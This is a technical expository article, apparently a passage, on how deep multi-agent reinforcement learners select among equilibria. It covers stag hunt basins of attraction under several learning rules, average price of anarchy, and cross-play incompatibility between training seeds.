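# Which Equilibrium Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learners Settle Into

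## The stag hunt and the question of which equilibrium is learned

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in the same environment. Each agent receives a numerical reward that depends on all the agents' choices, and it adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Deep versions use neural networks to choose the actions. Researchers describe these situations using game theory, where a game consists of the players, the actions open to each, and the payoff to each player from every combination of actions.

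Game theory's usual notion of a settled outcome is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing only its own strategy. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes it in learning terms, as a point where another round of improvement applied to any single agent changes nothing. Equilibria are therefore natural places for learning to stop, but many games have several, and the agents may earn much less in one than in another. Equilibrium selection is the problem of which one a group of learners reaches, which depends on the payoffs and on how the agents start, explore and update.

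### The running stag hunt

The standard example comes from a story in Rousseau's *A Discourse on Inequality*. Men hunting a deer will succeed only if each stays at his post, but any of them will run off after a hare that passes within reach. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, points out that Rousseau didn't say how much a hare or a share of the deer is worth, and these values matter a great deal.

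In the running example, or running stag hunt, two agents simultaneously choose whether to hunt stag or hare, without communicating. If both hunt stag, each gets 4. An agent that hunts stag alone gets 0, and an agent that hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does. In the table, the first number in each cell is the payoff to the agent choosing the row.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
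|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Two of the four cells are pure equilibria, meaning that neither agent randomises. If both agents hunt stag, either one would drop from 4 to 3 by switching to hare. If both hunt hare, either one would drop from 3 to 0 by switching to stag.

In a third, mixed equilibrium, each agent hunts stag with probability 0.75. Against such a partner, hunting stag earns 0.75 × 4 = 3 on average, the same as hare, so neither agent can do better by changing. The outcome is still poor, because the agents choose differently in 37.5 per cent of rounds and average no more than they would get from hare. The equilibrium is also fragile, since stag becomes strictly better if the partner hunts it slightly more often than 0.75, and hare becomes better if the partner hunts stag slightly less often.

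The figure of 0.75 follows from a short calculation that works for any game of this shape. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, write the four payoffs as h for hunting together, g for hunting alone, c for taking hare while the partner hunts, and m for hare when both take it. They count a game as a generalised stag hunt when h > c ≥ m > g. Suppose an agent expects its partner to hunt with probability p. Hunting then pays ph + (1 − p)g on average, and hare pays pc + (1 − p)m. The two are equal when p(h − c) = (1 − p)(m − g), which gives the indifference threshold:

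p* = (m − g) / ((h − c) + (m − g))

The agent does better to hunt stag above p* and hare below it. In the running example, p* = 3 / (1 + 3) = 0.75, so an agent needs to be at least 75 per cent sure that its partner will hunt stag before doing so is worth the risk, even though joint hunting is the best outcome for both. The value of p* also helps determine the two basins of attraction, which are the sets of starting points that lead to stag and to hare.

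### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Joint hunting is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, meaning that it gives every agent a higher payoff than the other equilibria do. Joint hare is the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game with two actions, this is the equilibrium whose action is the better choice for an agent that has no idea what its partner will do and treats the two actions as equally likely. Under that assumption, hunting yields 2 on average and hare yields 3. Equivalently, hare is risk-dominant if p* is above one half, and stag is risk-dominant if p* is below it.

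In *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026) express the same condition in terms of what an agent loses by switching actions alone. An agent that leaves joint hunting loses h − c, which is 1 in the running game. An agent that leaves joint hare loses m − g, which is 3. The equilibrium with the larger loss is risk-dominant.

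Payoff dominance compares only h with m. Risk dominance also depends on g and c, payoffs that nobody receives at either pure equilibrium. It is easy to see how much this matters by changing what a lone hunter gets and leaving the rest of the running game alone:

| Payoff to a lone hunter (g) | Threshold p* | Hunting against a coin-flipping partner | Risk-dominant equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.90 | −1 | hare |
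| 0 (running game) | 0.75 | 2 | hare |
| 1 | 0.67 | 2.5 | hare |
| 2 | 0.50 | 3 | neither |
| 2.5 | 0.33 | 3.25 | stag |

Hare has a payoff of 3 in every row, and both pure equilibria remain, with payoffs of 4 and 3. Hare is no longer risk-dominant once g rises above 2, but it is still the safe choice in the everyday sense, because its worst case of 3 is better than stag's, even when stag's is 2.5. Being safe and being risk-dominant are therefore different properties, though hare has both in the running game.

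Papers sometimes misapply these labels. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) uses a stag hunt that pays 4 for joint stag, 2 for hare and 0 for hunting alone, and describes the hare equilibrium as risk-dominant. The threshold p* in that game is exactly 0.5, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant. Peysakhovich and Lerer reverse the test in a footnote, where they call Hunt risk-dominant when p* exceeds 0.5, although they use p* correctly in the main text. Computing p* from the payoffs is safer than relying on the label. Whether risk dominance predicts what trained networks do is a separate empirical question.

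### Agents that learn independently

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions given what it observes. A policy network is a neural network that computes this rule, taking an observation as input and returning a probability for each action. The running stag hunt has nothing to observe and only two actions, so a policy is just one number, the probability of hunting. In a video game, "hunting" may be a long sequence of movements that the network must learn from pixels. The small game is still a useful model of the large one. When Peysakhovich and Lerer trained agents on several grid games and an Atari game with stag-hunt-like payoffs, each group ended up always taking either the risky course or the safe one.

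In Q-learning, one of two common families of learning rule, an agent keeps an estimate of how much each action is worth, moves that estimate towards each reward it receives, and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose an agent in the running example values hunting at 3.2 and hare at 3, and moves its estimates a tenth of the way towards each new reward. If it hunts alone once, it gets a reward of 0, and its estimate for hunting falls to 2.88. The agent now prefers hare, even if its partner still hunts four times in five and hunting is still worth 3.2 on average. The partner then hunts alone more often, so its own estimate for hunting falls too.

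Policy gradient methods directly adjust the parameters of the policy network to make actions with better than average results more likely. If the partner hunts stag with probability q, hunting stag earns 4q on average and hunting hare earns 3. The average update therefore makes hunting stag more likely when q is above 0.75 and less likely when q is below it. A player who reasons about the partner's behavior would switch choices at the same threshold, although the network has no concept of a partner.

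That last description fits an independent learner, an agent that treats the other agents as part of its environment and improves only its own return. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) gives a strict version of the protocol. Each player sees only its own actions, observations and rewards, keeps its policy fixed during an episode, then updates it on its own. The players share no information, although they agree beforehand to run the same algorithm.

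A learner can correctly treat its partner as part of the environment when the partner's behaviour is fixed. If the partner always hunts stag, the learner gets 4 for stag and 3 for hare. If the partner always hunts hare, the learner gets 0 for stag and 3 for hare. Garrido-Merchán explains that this reasoning fails when all agents are learning at once, because each agent's estimates then average over partner behaviour that has since changed. Each agent's own actions also contribute to those changes.

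The same problem arises in common-payoff games, where all agents receive the same reward and so have no conflicting interests. Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which matching on one action pays both agents 3, matching on the other pays both 1, and a mismatch pays nothing. A central controller choosing both actions would immediately choose the pair that pays 3. For two separate learners, the formula gives a threshold of 0.25, much lower than in the running stag hunt. An agent that expects its partner to pick the better action less than 25% of the time still does best by picking the worse one.

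### Whether learning settles, and where

We can ask three separate questions about a training run: whether the policies converge, whether they converge to an equilibrium, and, in a game with several equilibria, which one they reach. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) also treats types of convergence and equilibrium selection as separate topics.

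Some learners never settle into an equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán ran multiplicative weights, a rule that shifts probability towards actions with a higher running total of payoff, on rock-paper-scissors. In the game's only equilibrium, both players choose each action a third of the time. One agent began by playing rock with probability 0.4. After two thousand steps that probability was 0.138, and the two agents were much further from the equilibrium than when they started. The return stayed at zero throughout, so a plot of it would have looked as if the agents had converged.

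Peysakhovich and Lerer note that if independent learners converge to deterministic strategies, they have reached a Nash equilibrium. Agents that keep some randomness in their choices may settle somewhere slightly different. The economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no smooth, memoryless, deterministic learning process in which each agent ignores the others' payoffs can reach a Nash equilibrium in every game. But Hart and Mas-Colell later showed, as Garrido-Merchán records, that rules with two rounds of memory and some randomisation can reach pure equilibria wherever those exist.

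The stag hunt is much easier on both counts, which makes it useful for studying selection. Two agents that have learned to take hare have a flat learning curve and stable policies. They also pass the standard test for equilibrium, because the sum of what each could gain by changing alone is zero. That sum is also zero for two stag hunters, so these diagnostics don't reveal that the hare hunters are earning a quarter less than they could. Zhang, Zardini and colleagues (2024), in *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, observe that the field has produced many algorithms that converge to equilibria, but that the equilibria are often not unique and vary widely in efficiency. A proof of convergence therefore doesn't establish how much the agents will earn.

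One theoretical approach to equilibrium selection studies agents whose learning rules include occasional random choices, so that they can always move from one equilibrium to another. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) calls a state stochastically stable if the long-run share of time spent there stays above zero as this randomness approaches zero.

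### Ranked equilibria and equal conventions

In the stag hunt, both agents prefer the stag equilibrium to the hare equilibrium. Drivers choosing between the left and right side of the road have no such shared preference. Suppose two drivers get 1 each if they keep to the same side and 0 if they don't. The two equilibria have equal payoffs and the threshold is exactly 0.5, so neither is payoff-dominant or risk-dominant. Each is a convention, a way to coordinate that works only if the partner follows it too.

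Three methods that can steer learners towards stag do not help drivers choose between left and right. The prosocial agent of Peysakhovich and Lerer maximises (1 − α) times its own reward plus α times its partner's. Two drivers always receive the same reward, so the prosociality weight α has no effect on the sum. Changing the agents' attitude to risk fails for a similar reason. Mohammadi and colleagues show that when both equilibria give the same reward, and both kinds of mismatch do too, the threshold stays at one half whatever the risk attitude. Optimism does not help either, because an agent that assumes its partner will respond in the best possible way values stag at 4 and hare at 3, but left and right at 1 each. Drivers need something that breaks the tie in the same direction for both of them.

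The two games also differ in when the agents lose payoff. Two agents that have learned to hunt hare each get 1 less per round than they would by hunting stag, and anyone who knows the payoffs can see the loss. Two agents that have learned to drive on the left lose nothing until one of them meets a driver trained elsewhere to keep right, and then both drivers get 0.

Many tasks contain both problems. Suppose the stag can be caught at either of two equally good spots, but only if both agents go to the same one. The agents then have to prefer stag to hare and also agree on a spot. Optimism alone would send both of them after the stag, but if each chose a spot at random, they would go to different spots half the time.

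## How starting policies divide between the equilibria

In the running stag hunt example, let x be the first agent's probability of hunting stag and y the second's. Each pair of starting policies is a point (x, y) in a square, with joint stag at the corner (1, 1), joint hare at (0, 0) and the mixed equilibrium at (0.75, 0.75). A learning rule moves the point around the square. A curve called the separatrix divides the stag basin from the hare basin.

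For much of the square, we can tell which equilibrium the agents will reach without knowing the exact learning rule, as long as each agent moves towards the action that currently has the higher expected payoff. If both agents start with a probability of playing stag above the threshold of 0.75, both probabilities keep rising and the agents reach the stag equilibrium. These starts make up 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% of the square. If both start below 0.75, which covers 56.25% of the square, they reach the hare equilibrium.

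The remaining 37.5% are split starts, in which one agent starts above the threshold and the other below. The agent above 0.75 drifts towards hare because its partner hunts stag too rarely, while the partner drifts towards stag. If the partner crosses 0.75 first, both agents are above the threshold and they reach stag. Otherwise they reach hare. The outcome depends on how fast each agent moves, which differs between learning rules.

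Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, proved an upper bound on the chance that policy gradient reaches stag from a uniformly random start. With ε = (h − c)/(m − g), which is 1/3 here, the bound is (2ε + ε²)/(1 + 2ε + ε²), or 43.75%. This equals the part of the square where at least one agent starts above 0.75, so the bound includes every split start as a success, and the true share is much lower.

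### The boundary under replicator dynamics

Replicator dynamics come from evolutionary biology, where they describe how a strategy spreads through a population when it does better than average. They are also the continuous-time limit of multiplicative weights, as Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) note in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*. An action's probability grows in proportion to its current value and to its advantage over the agent's average payoff. Hunting pays the first agent 4y and its average payoff is 4xy + 3(1 − x), so the advantage of hunting is (1 − x)(4y − 3). Writing x′ for the rate of change of x, this gives:

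x′ = x(1 − x)(4y − 3)

y′ = y(1 − y)(4x − 3)

To find the separatrix, divide the second equation by the first, which removes time, and put the y terms on one side and the x terms on the other:

(4y − 3) dy / (y(1 − y)) = (4x − 3) dx / (x(1 − x))

The fraction on the right equals 1/(1 − x) − 3/x, and its integral is −ln(1 − x) − 3 ln x. The left side has the same form in y, so the ratio of x³(1 − x) to y³(1 − y) stays constant throughout learning.

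At the mixed equilibrium this ratio is 1, so any path that leads into that point must satisfy

x³(1 − x) = y³(1 − y).

Two identical agents move away from the mixed equilibrium along the diagonal x = y. The separatrix, which divides the starts that reach stag from those that don't, has the equation x² + xy + y² = (x + y)(x² + y²) and runs from (0, 1) through (0.75, 0.75) to (1, 0). The area above it is 3(4 − π)/16, so about 16.1% of uniformly drawn starts reach stag.

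### The same game under other learning rules

Now suppose each agent does plain gradient ascent on its probability of hunting. The first agent's average payoff has slope 4y − 3 in x, so x′ = 4y − 3 and likewise y′ = 4x − 3. The sum x + y therefore changes at rate 4(x + y − 1.5), so it grows if it starts above 1.5 and shrinks if it starts below. The boundary between the basins is the line x + y = 1.5, and the stag basin is a triangle covering 12.5% of the square.

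The two rules can lead from the same starting policies to different equilibria. Suppose one agent hunts stag with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.5. Under gradient ascent, the first agent falls to 0.75 by the time the second has climbed to only 0.6, and both then settle on hare. Under replicator dynamics, the factor x(1 − x) slows the first agent's fall because its probability is close to 1. It is still at about 0.90 when the second agent reaches 0.75, and both settle on stag.

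Most policy networks follow neither rule exactly. They produce a score for each action, called a logit, and a softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) showed that policy gradient on the logits gives the replicator equation with an extra factor of the action's own probability. For two actions, the formula reduces to x′ = 2x²(1 − x)²(4y − 3). Learning slows more near 0 and 1 than under the replicator equation, because a given change in the logits moves a probability less there.

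All three rules therefore contain the same incentive, 4y − 3, and differ only in the factor multiplying it. For softmax policy gradient, the separatrix pairs unequal values of x and y for which 3/x + 1/(1 − x) + 2 ln((1 − x)/x) has the same value when y replaces x. About 20% of the square lies on the stag side, according to numerical integration.

| Learning rule | Multiplier on 4y − 3 | Starts that reach stag | Split starts that reach stag |
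|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on probabilities | 1 | 12.5% | 17% |
| Replicator dynamics | x(1 − x) | 16.1% | 26% |
| Softmax policy gradient | 2x²(1 − x)² | about 20% | about 38% |

The same game thus has different basins under different rules, even though at every point the rules all push each agent toward the same action. Slowing near the edges helps stag here because the threshold is high. An agent above 0.75 is fairly close to 1 and so moves slowly, while many of the partners below 0.75 are in the middle of the range and move quickly.

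The advantage reverses when the threshold is low. Sakos, Leonardos and colleagues (2024), in *Beating Price of Anarchy and Gradient Descent without Regret in Potential Games*, compared gradient ascent with replicator dynamics in symmetric two-action coordination games. They proved that gradient ascent reaches the payoff-dominant equilibrium from more starting policies than replicator dynamics does if and only if that equilibrium is also risk-dominant. Both rules belong to a family that scales each action's update by its probability raised to the power q, with q = 0 for gradient ascent and q = 1 for the replicator. Their plots suggest the basin changes steadily as q increases, but they did not prove this for the whole family.

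### Which payoffs matter

Under all these rules, the basins depend on the payoffs only through the threshold p*. Suppose we add 100 to both of an agent's payoffs whenever its partner hunts. Joint hunting now gives 104, taking hare beside a hunter gives 103 and joint hare still gives 3. The gain from hunting rather than taking hare hasn't changed, so the learning paths haven't either. Under replicator dynamics, the agents still settle on hare from 84% of starts, even though they now miss out on 101 instead of 1. Piliouras and colleagues state the general principle that adding an amount to an agent's payoffs leaves the learning trajectories unchanged if the amount depends only on the other agents' actions.

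The payoff to a lone hunter matters because it changes p*. When p* is at least 0.5, gradient ascent reaches stag from a share 2(1 − p*)² of the square. If a lone hunter gets −6 instead of 0, p* is 0.9 and the share falls to 2%. If a lone hunter gets 2, p* is 0.5 and all three rules divide the square equally between the two equilibria.

In terms of ε, the share is 2ε²/(1 + ε)², so the number of random restarts needed to find stag grows like 1/ε² as ε approaches 0. Tang and colleagues' bound implies only that it grows at least as fast as 1/ε.

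Tang and colleagues also trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method. In their games, each agent received 4 if both hunted stag and 1 if both hunted hare. If only one hunted stag, it received −5, −20, −50 or −100, depending on the game, and the other received 3. The gradient-ascent formula predicts that 4% of starting policies lead to joint stag under the mildest penalty and 0.02% under the harshest. In ten runs per game, the agents rarely reached joint stag, and did so less often as the penalty grew. This trend matches the formula, but ten runs are too few to test the predicted percentages.

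### Average performance over all starts

Once we know the basins, we can calculate learners' average payoff. Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, weight the payoff at each equilibrium by the share of starts that lead to it. In the running game under replicator dynamics, this gives 0.161 × 4 + 0.839 × 3 = 3.16 per agent. Dividing the best possible payoff by this average gives 1.27, a ratio they call the average price of anarchy. The ordinary price of anarchy divides by the worst equilibrium's payoff instead, which gives 4/3, or 1.33.

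The calculation has to account for the possibility that a learner never settles, or settles at an unstable equilibrium. Panageas and Piliouras proved that replicator dynamics converge to a single point from every start in network coordination games, where linked pairs of agents share payoffs, and in linear congestion games, where the cost of a resource rises linearly with the number of users. They also proved that the starts leading to unstable equilibria have zero total volume, just as the separatrix has zero area in our square. Only the basins of stable equilibria therefore contribute to the average.

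To measure those basins, they look for quantities that stay constant during learning, such as the ratio derived above. In their stag hunt, a player gets 5 if both hunt stag, 4 for hunting hare while the other hunts stag, 2 if both hunt hare, and 0 for hunting stag alone. Stag is therefore the better choice when the other player hunts it with probability above 2/3. If p is a player's probability of hunting stag, the ratio between the two players' values of p²(1 − p) stays constant, and 26.4% of starting policies reach the stag equilibrium. The running game has the same basins if a player who hunts stag alone gets 1.

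In larger games, it is harder to find the exact area of starting points that leads to each equilibrium. For a network in which one central agent plays with several others, there is a procedure that determines, without simulating the learning, which equilibrium a given starting point will reach.

They also studied coordination games that give both agents 1 for matching on one action, w for matching on the other and 0 for a mismatch. The ordinary price of anarchy in this class has no upper limit, because w can be as large as we like, but the highest average price of anarchy is between 1.15 and 1.21. This bound doesn't carry over to stag hunts. The stag hunt in our running example has the same learning paths as the coordination game with w = 3, with hare in place of the action that gives w. Most starts lead to the better equilibrium in the coordination game, where the average price of anarchy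 is 1.12, but the same starts lead to the worse one in the stag hunt, where it is 1.27.

Sakos and colleagues extended the comparison to games with up to 20 actions, again paying agents only when their actions match. They sampled 100 games of each size and ran each rule from 1,000 starts per game. With 20 actions, the average ratio was 1.11 for gradient ascent and 1.21 for replicator dynamics. The best-paying match was also the least risky in these games, so gradient ascent did better, as their theorem would suggest. The experiments didn't cover large games in which the best-paying match isn't the least risky.

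Weighting equilibria by basin size can also show that a bad equilibrium hardly matters. Piliouras and colleagues proved that the worst pure equilibria in some standard congestion games attract only a zero-volume set of starting points. Worst-case guarantees for those games therefore describe outcomes that learners almost never reach. The hare equilibrium, by contrast, attracts most of the square under every rule considered here.

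### Actions that no equilibrium uses

An action can affect the basins even if no agent uses it at any equilibrium. Suppose each agent in the running example can also stay in camp. If the partner stays in camp, a hunter gets 0 and an agent taking hare gets 3, just as if the partner had taken hare. An agent that stays in camp always gets less than 3, so staying is never a best response and the equilibria are the same as before.

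Two agents following replicator dynamics both start by hunting with probability 0.7, taking hare with probability 0.1 and staying in camp with probability 0.2. If camp yields −100, they abandon it almost at once. Its probability passes to the other two actions in proportion to their current probabilities, which raises hunting to about 0.875. This is above the threshold, so the agents reach stag. If camp yields 2.9, they abandon it slowly. Hunting at first yields 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, the lowest payoff of the three actions, so its probability falls and the agents end up at hare. Nearby starts behave the same way, so changing the payoff of an action that no equilibrium uses moves part of the square from one basin to the other.

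Useless actions can also interfere with the learning rule itself. Hennes and colleagues trained a softmax learner on matching pennies against an opponent that played heads for the first 40% of rounds and tails for the rest. The learner's regret, its shortfall against the best fixed action in hindsight, grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. When they added an action that forfeited the round, regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. Multiplicative weights had nearly constant regret in both cases. The experiment didn't measure basins of attraction, but a delay in learning like this could easily change which agent crosses the threshold first in a stag hunt.

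### What local convergence guarantees

Basin calculations need a game simple enough to solve. A more general result comes from Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022), in *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria*. Their theorem covers games with any finite number of agents, states and actions, in which every episode eventually ends. Let π stand for all the agents' policies together, π* for an equilibrium, and v(π) for the list of gradients of each agent's own return. The equilibrium is stable if

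⟨v(π), π − π*⟩ < 0 for every π ≠ π* sufficiently close to π*.

The brackets mean that we multiply matching entries and add the results. If the total is negative, the gradients point, on balance, back towards the equilibrium.

In the running game, the total near stag is (4y − 3)(x − 1) + (4x − 3)(y − 1). This is −0.12 at (0.9, 0.9) and stays negative closer to the corner. Near hare, the total is (4y − 3)x + (4x − 3)y, which is −0.52 at (0.1, 0.1). Both pure equilibria are therefore stable. The mixed equilibrium is unstable because moving both agents from 0.75 to 0.8 gives a total of +0.02, and smaller moves in that direction also give a positive total.

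The theorem also requires the step size in episode n to have the form γ/(n + k)^a, with a greater than 1/2 and at most 1. Any systematic error in the gradient estimates must shrink like 1/n^b, with a + b > 1, and the random error may grow no faster than n^s, with a − s > 1/2. Under these conditions, every stable equilibrium has a neighbourhood from which the policies converge to it with probability at least 1 − δ. A small enough γ or a large enough k makes δ as small as desired. If the agents estimate gradients only from their own rewards, a must exceed 2/3 and their exploration must fade at a suitable rate.

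This is a strong result about the policies the agents actually play, whereas many earlier guarantees concern an average over training or the best policy found along the way. But it applies equally to stag and hare, which each have their own neighbourhood, and it doesn't establish which one a given start will enter. Giannou and colleagues explain that no global guarantee is possible in general, because games can have several equilibria and learning can fall into cycles. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the probability of entering the right neighbourhood as a separate problem.

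### From two probabilities to a network

The theorem covers policies stored as a table of probabilities, and Giannou and colleagues left deep networks for future work. The basin calculation is also hard to extend to deep networks. A policy network may have thousands of parameters or more, so its separatrix is a surface in a space with that many dimensions, and nobody has a conserved quantity from which to derive it. The parameters also affect what the agent does across many observations, so an update that makes it more willing to hunt in one situation can change its behavior in another.

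Random initial weights also don't usually produce a uniform distribution over probabilities. If the final layer has small weights, the logits are nearly equal and both agents start close to 0.5. That point is in the hare basin under all three rules, so the chance of reaching stag is close to zero, compared with 12.5% to 20% under a uniform draw. If the logits are very widely spread, most agents start almost certain to hunt stag or almost certain not to. Under softmax policy gradient, the share of starts on the stag side then approaches one half. Panageas and Piliouras allow any starting distribution in place of the uniform one, but we would need to know the distribution over policies that the weights produce.

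Many of those widely spread starts would take a very long time to reach an equilibrium, because softmax agents' policies hardly change when they are nearly certain of an action. Other learning rules can also be slow. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues proved in *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* that a family of rules including multiplicative weights can take exponential time to reach an equilibrium, even with two players. A start in the stag basin may therefore not reach stag within the training budget.

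Sampling noise blurs the boundary between the basins, so a starting policy determines only the probability of reaching the stag equilibrium. Suppose both agents hunt stag with probability 0.8, which is inside the stag basin, and each updates after watching its partner for ten rounds. In 32% of such batches, the partner hunts stag seven times or fewer, which makes hare look better. Small update steps average out these errors, but a run of unlucky batches can still carry the agents across the boundary.

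Researchers can estimate the share of starting policies that lead to each equilibrium by training repeatedly from random starts, though this takes many runs. In a stag hunt where each agent's policy is a single probability, Shcherbinin and colleagues found that ordinary policy gradient reached stag from 27.0% of the points on a 21 × 21 grid, compared with 42.6% for an opponent-aware update. When they used 100 random seeds instead, ordinary policy gradient again reached stag 27% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 36%. Another experiment with 80 seeds gave 31%.

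## Random seeds and incompatible conventions

Shcherbinin and colleagues trained agents 100 times on the same stag hunt with the same learning rule, but some runs ended at stag and others at hare. The runs differed only in their random seed, the number from which a program generates all its pseudo-random choices. In deep training, a new seed changes the networks' initial weights, the actions agents sample while exploring, the chance events in the environment and the order in which the learner goes through its data.

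### How an early accident becomes a convention

The two drivers get 1 each for keeping to the same side and 0 otherwise, and they keep left with probabilities x and y. The first driver gets y on average from keeping left and 1 − y from keeping right, so under plain gradient ascent x′ = 2y − 1 and, by symmetry, y′ = 2x − 1. The sum x + y − 1 therefore moves away from zero at a rate of twice its size, while the difference between x and y shrinks. Networks with small final-layer weights start with both probabilities close to 0.5, where x + y − 1 is almost zero. The drivers end up on the left if the seed starts them both at 0.51 and on the right if it starts them both at 0.49.

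Sampling has the same effect even when the initial weights favour neither side. If two drivers each start with a 0.5 probability of keeping left, a driver who watches the other for ten rounds will see an even split only 25% of the time. Otherwise one side looks better, so the driver starts to favour it, which gives the other a reason to favour it too. Once both keep left 95% of the time, a batch of ten rounds makes right look better about three times in a million. The first few batches can therefore settle which side both drivers use, and thousands of later batches won't reverse it.

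The seed matters much less in the running stag hunt. Starting policies near 0.5 are well inside the hare basin, so nearly every seed leads to hare. If twenty runs all reach hare, they show that hare attracts the usual starting policies, but not that it is the only equilibrium.

### Measuring compatibility with cross-play

A pair of drivers who keep left and a pair who keep right both get 1 in every round, so their self-play scores are the same. Cross-play reveals the difference by pairing agents from separate training runs. Researchers usually arrange the results in a matrix, with self-play on the diagonal and cross-play everywhere else.

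Here is the matrix for four imaginary runs of the stag hunt with two equally good hunting spots. Each number is the payoff to the agent from the run named in the row.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Run 1 (hunts at north spot)** | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Run 2 (hunts at north spot)** | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Run 3 (hunts at south spot)** | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| **Run 4 (takes hare)** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

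Runs 1 and 2 found the same convention, so each scores 4 both with itself and with the other. Run 3 also scores 4 in self-play but 0 with every other run. The average score is 3.75 in self-play and 1.42 in cross-play, and the gap between these averages is the usual summary of incompatibility.

The summary can mislead in games like this one. Run 4 has the best average in cross-play, at 3, because hare pays the same with any partner. Choosing agents by their own cross-play payoff would therefore favour the inefficient equilibrium. The same can happen in common-payoff games. If an agent that took hare always earned 3 for its partner as well as for itself, Run 4 would still have the best average in cross-play. For common-payoff games with two players, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, average the two ways of assigning roles:

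XP(π, ρ) = ½ [J(π₁, ρ₂) + J(ρ₁, π₂)]

Here π and ρ are the pairs of policies from two runs, the subscripts mark the first and second roles, and J is the expected return.

### How often separate runs agree

In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021), Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues trained 320 pairs of agents on each of two small games and sorted the pairs by the convention they learned. In the first game, two agents each pull one of two levers, twice. They get 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch in each round, and each agent sees the other's choice after the first round. The training method, Other-Play, randomly relabels the levers so that the agents can't settle on one in advance and have to choose at random in the first round. If they happen to match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. Either plan has an expected return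 of 0.5, but if one agent plans to repeat and the other plans to switch, their expected return is −0.5.

To sort the runs, the researchers played every pair of runs together for 256 episodes. A run joined an existing class if its score with that class was less than 0.6 below its score with its own partner. Otherwise, it started a new class. This produced two classes, of 163 and 157 runs.

The second game has three rounds and gives one agent an extra task, which makes the two roles distinguishable. After a mismatch, one agent has to switch levers while the other stays, and the runs differed in which agent switched. They also differed in whether both agents repeated or both switched after a match. These two differences divided the runs into four classes, containing 44%, 21%, 19% and 16% of them. Two runs drawn at random have about a 30% chance of being in the same class. In a sample of ten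 runs, the average cross-play return was 0.90, compared with a best possible return of 2.

When the classes are unequal, developers could coordinate by agreeing to use whichever policy comes out of training most often, as Treutlein and colleagues point out. This should work in the second game, where the largest class is twice the size of the next, but it wouldn't work in the first, where two equally likely classes could easily have produced the split by chance.

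Agents trained from different seeds can also coordinate poorly on larger tasks. In *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2024) trained teams with five standard algorithms on a predator-prey task and several StarCraft battles. Overall, teams that had trained together earned more reward than teams that mixed agents from different seeds of the same algorithm. This shows that different seeds can produce incompatible teams, but not how often they do, because the researchers chose tasks where the effect was significant and dropped at least four others, including three StarCraft battles.

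Teams can also combine agents trained by different algorithms, which changes the seed as well. In a battle of five marines against six, where the maximum score is 20, VDN and MAPPO teams scored 17.2 and 18.8 on their own but only 8.8 when mixed. With ten marines against eleven, both scored 19.9 on their own and 16.5 when mixed. The drop in score with unfamiliar partners thus depends heavily on how much the task needs a shared plan.

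Even within one game, the kitchen layout can matter. In Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen and earn rewards by delivering soup. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained five seeds of ordinary self-play at each of two entropy coefficients, which set how strongly training rewards random behaviour. They also trained five seeds of each of two methods that produce pairs of deliberately different policies. This gave a 30 × 30 cross-play grid for each kitchen, with 1,000 games per cell.

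In two kitchens that allow several strategies, self-play agents from different seeds scored very low when paired. In two simpler kitchens, agents from different seeds often settled on the same strategy and worked well together. But in one of the simpler kitchens, where one cook has to pass ingredients to the other, the five runs with a lower entropy coefficient were completely incompatible with the five that had a higher one. Agreement between seeds may therefore depend on using the same entropy coefficient.

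Agents can score poorly in cross-play even when the game doesn't force them to choose between conventions. In the smallest kitchen, one self-play policy scored 240 with its own partner and 4.6 with a partner trained to expose its weaknesses. The policy relied on the cooks moving around each other clockwise, and the new partner moved anticlockwise. Lauffer and colleagues also used their own method to train two pairs of cooks to be as different as possible, while requiring each policy to be a best reply to some partner. These cooks scored 240 even across pairs, so good play in that kitchen doesn't require a fixed direction. An older method, which rewards low cross-play scores without that requirement, produced cooks that scored 240 with their own partners and 1.25 with others. In cross-play, they blocked the plate dispenser.

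Separate developers would each write their own code, so their agents would differ in more than their seeds. In August 2026, Wolski and colleagues tested whether these differences cause further losses. They trained 176 policies with Other-Play on Yokai, a cooperative benchmark, using 22 implementations with eight seeds each. The implementations varied in network architecture, weight initialisation, learning-rate schedule, discount factor and several other details. The researchers discarded 11 implementations whose average self-play score was below 5.

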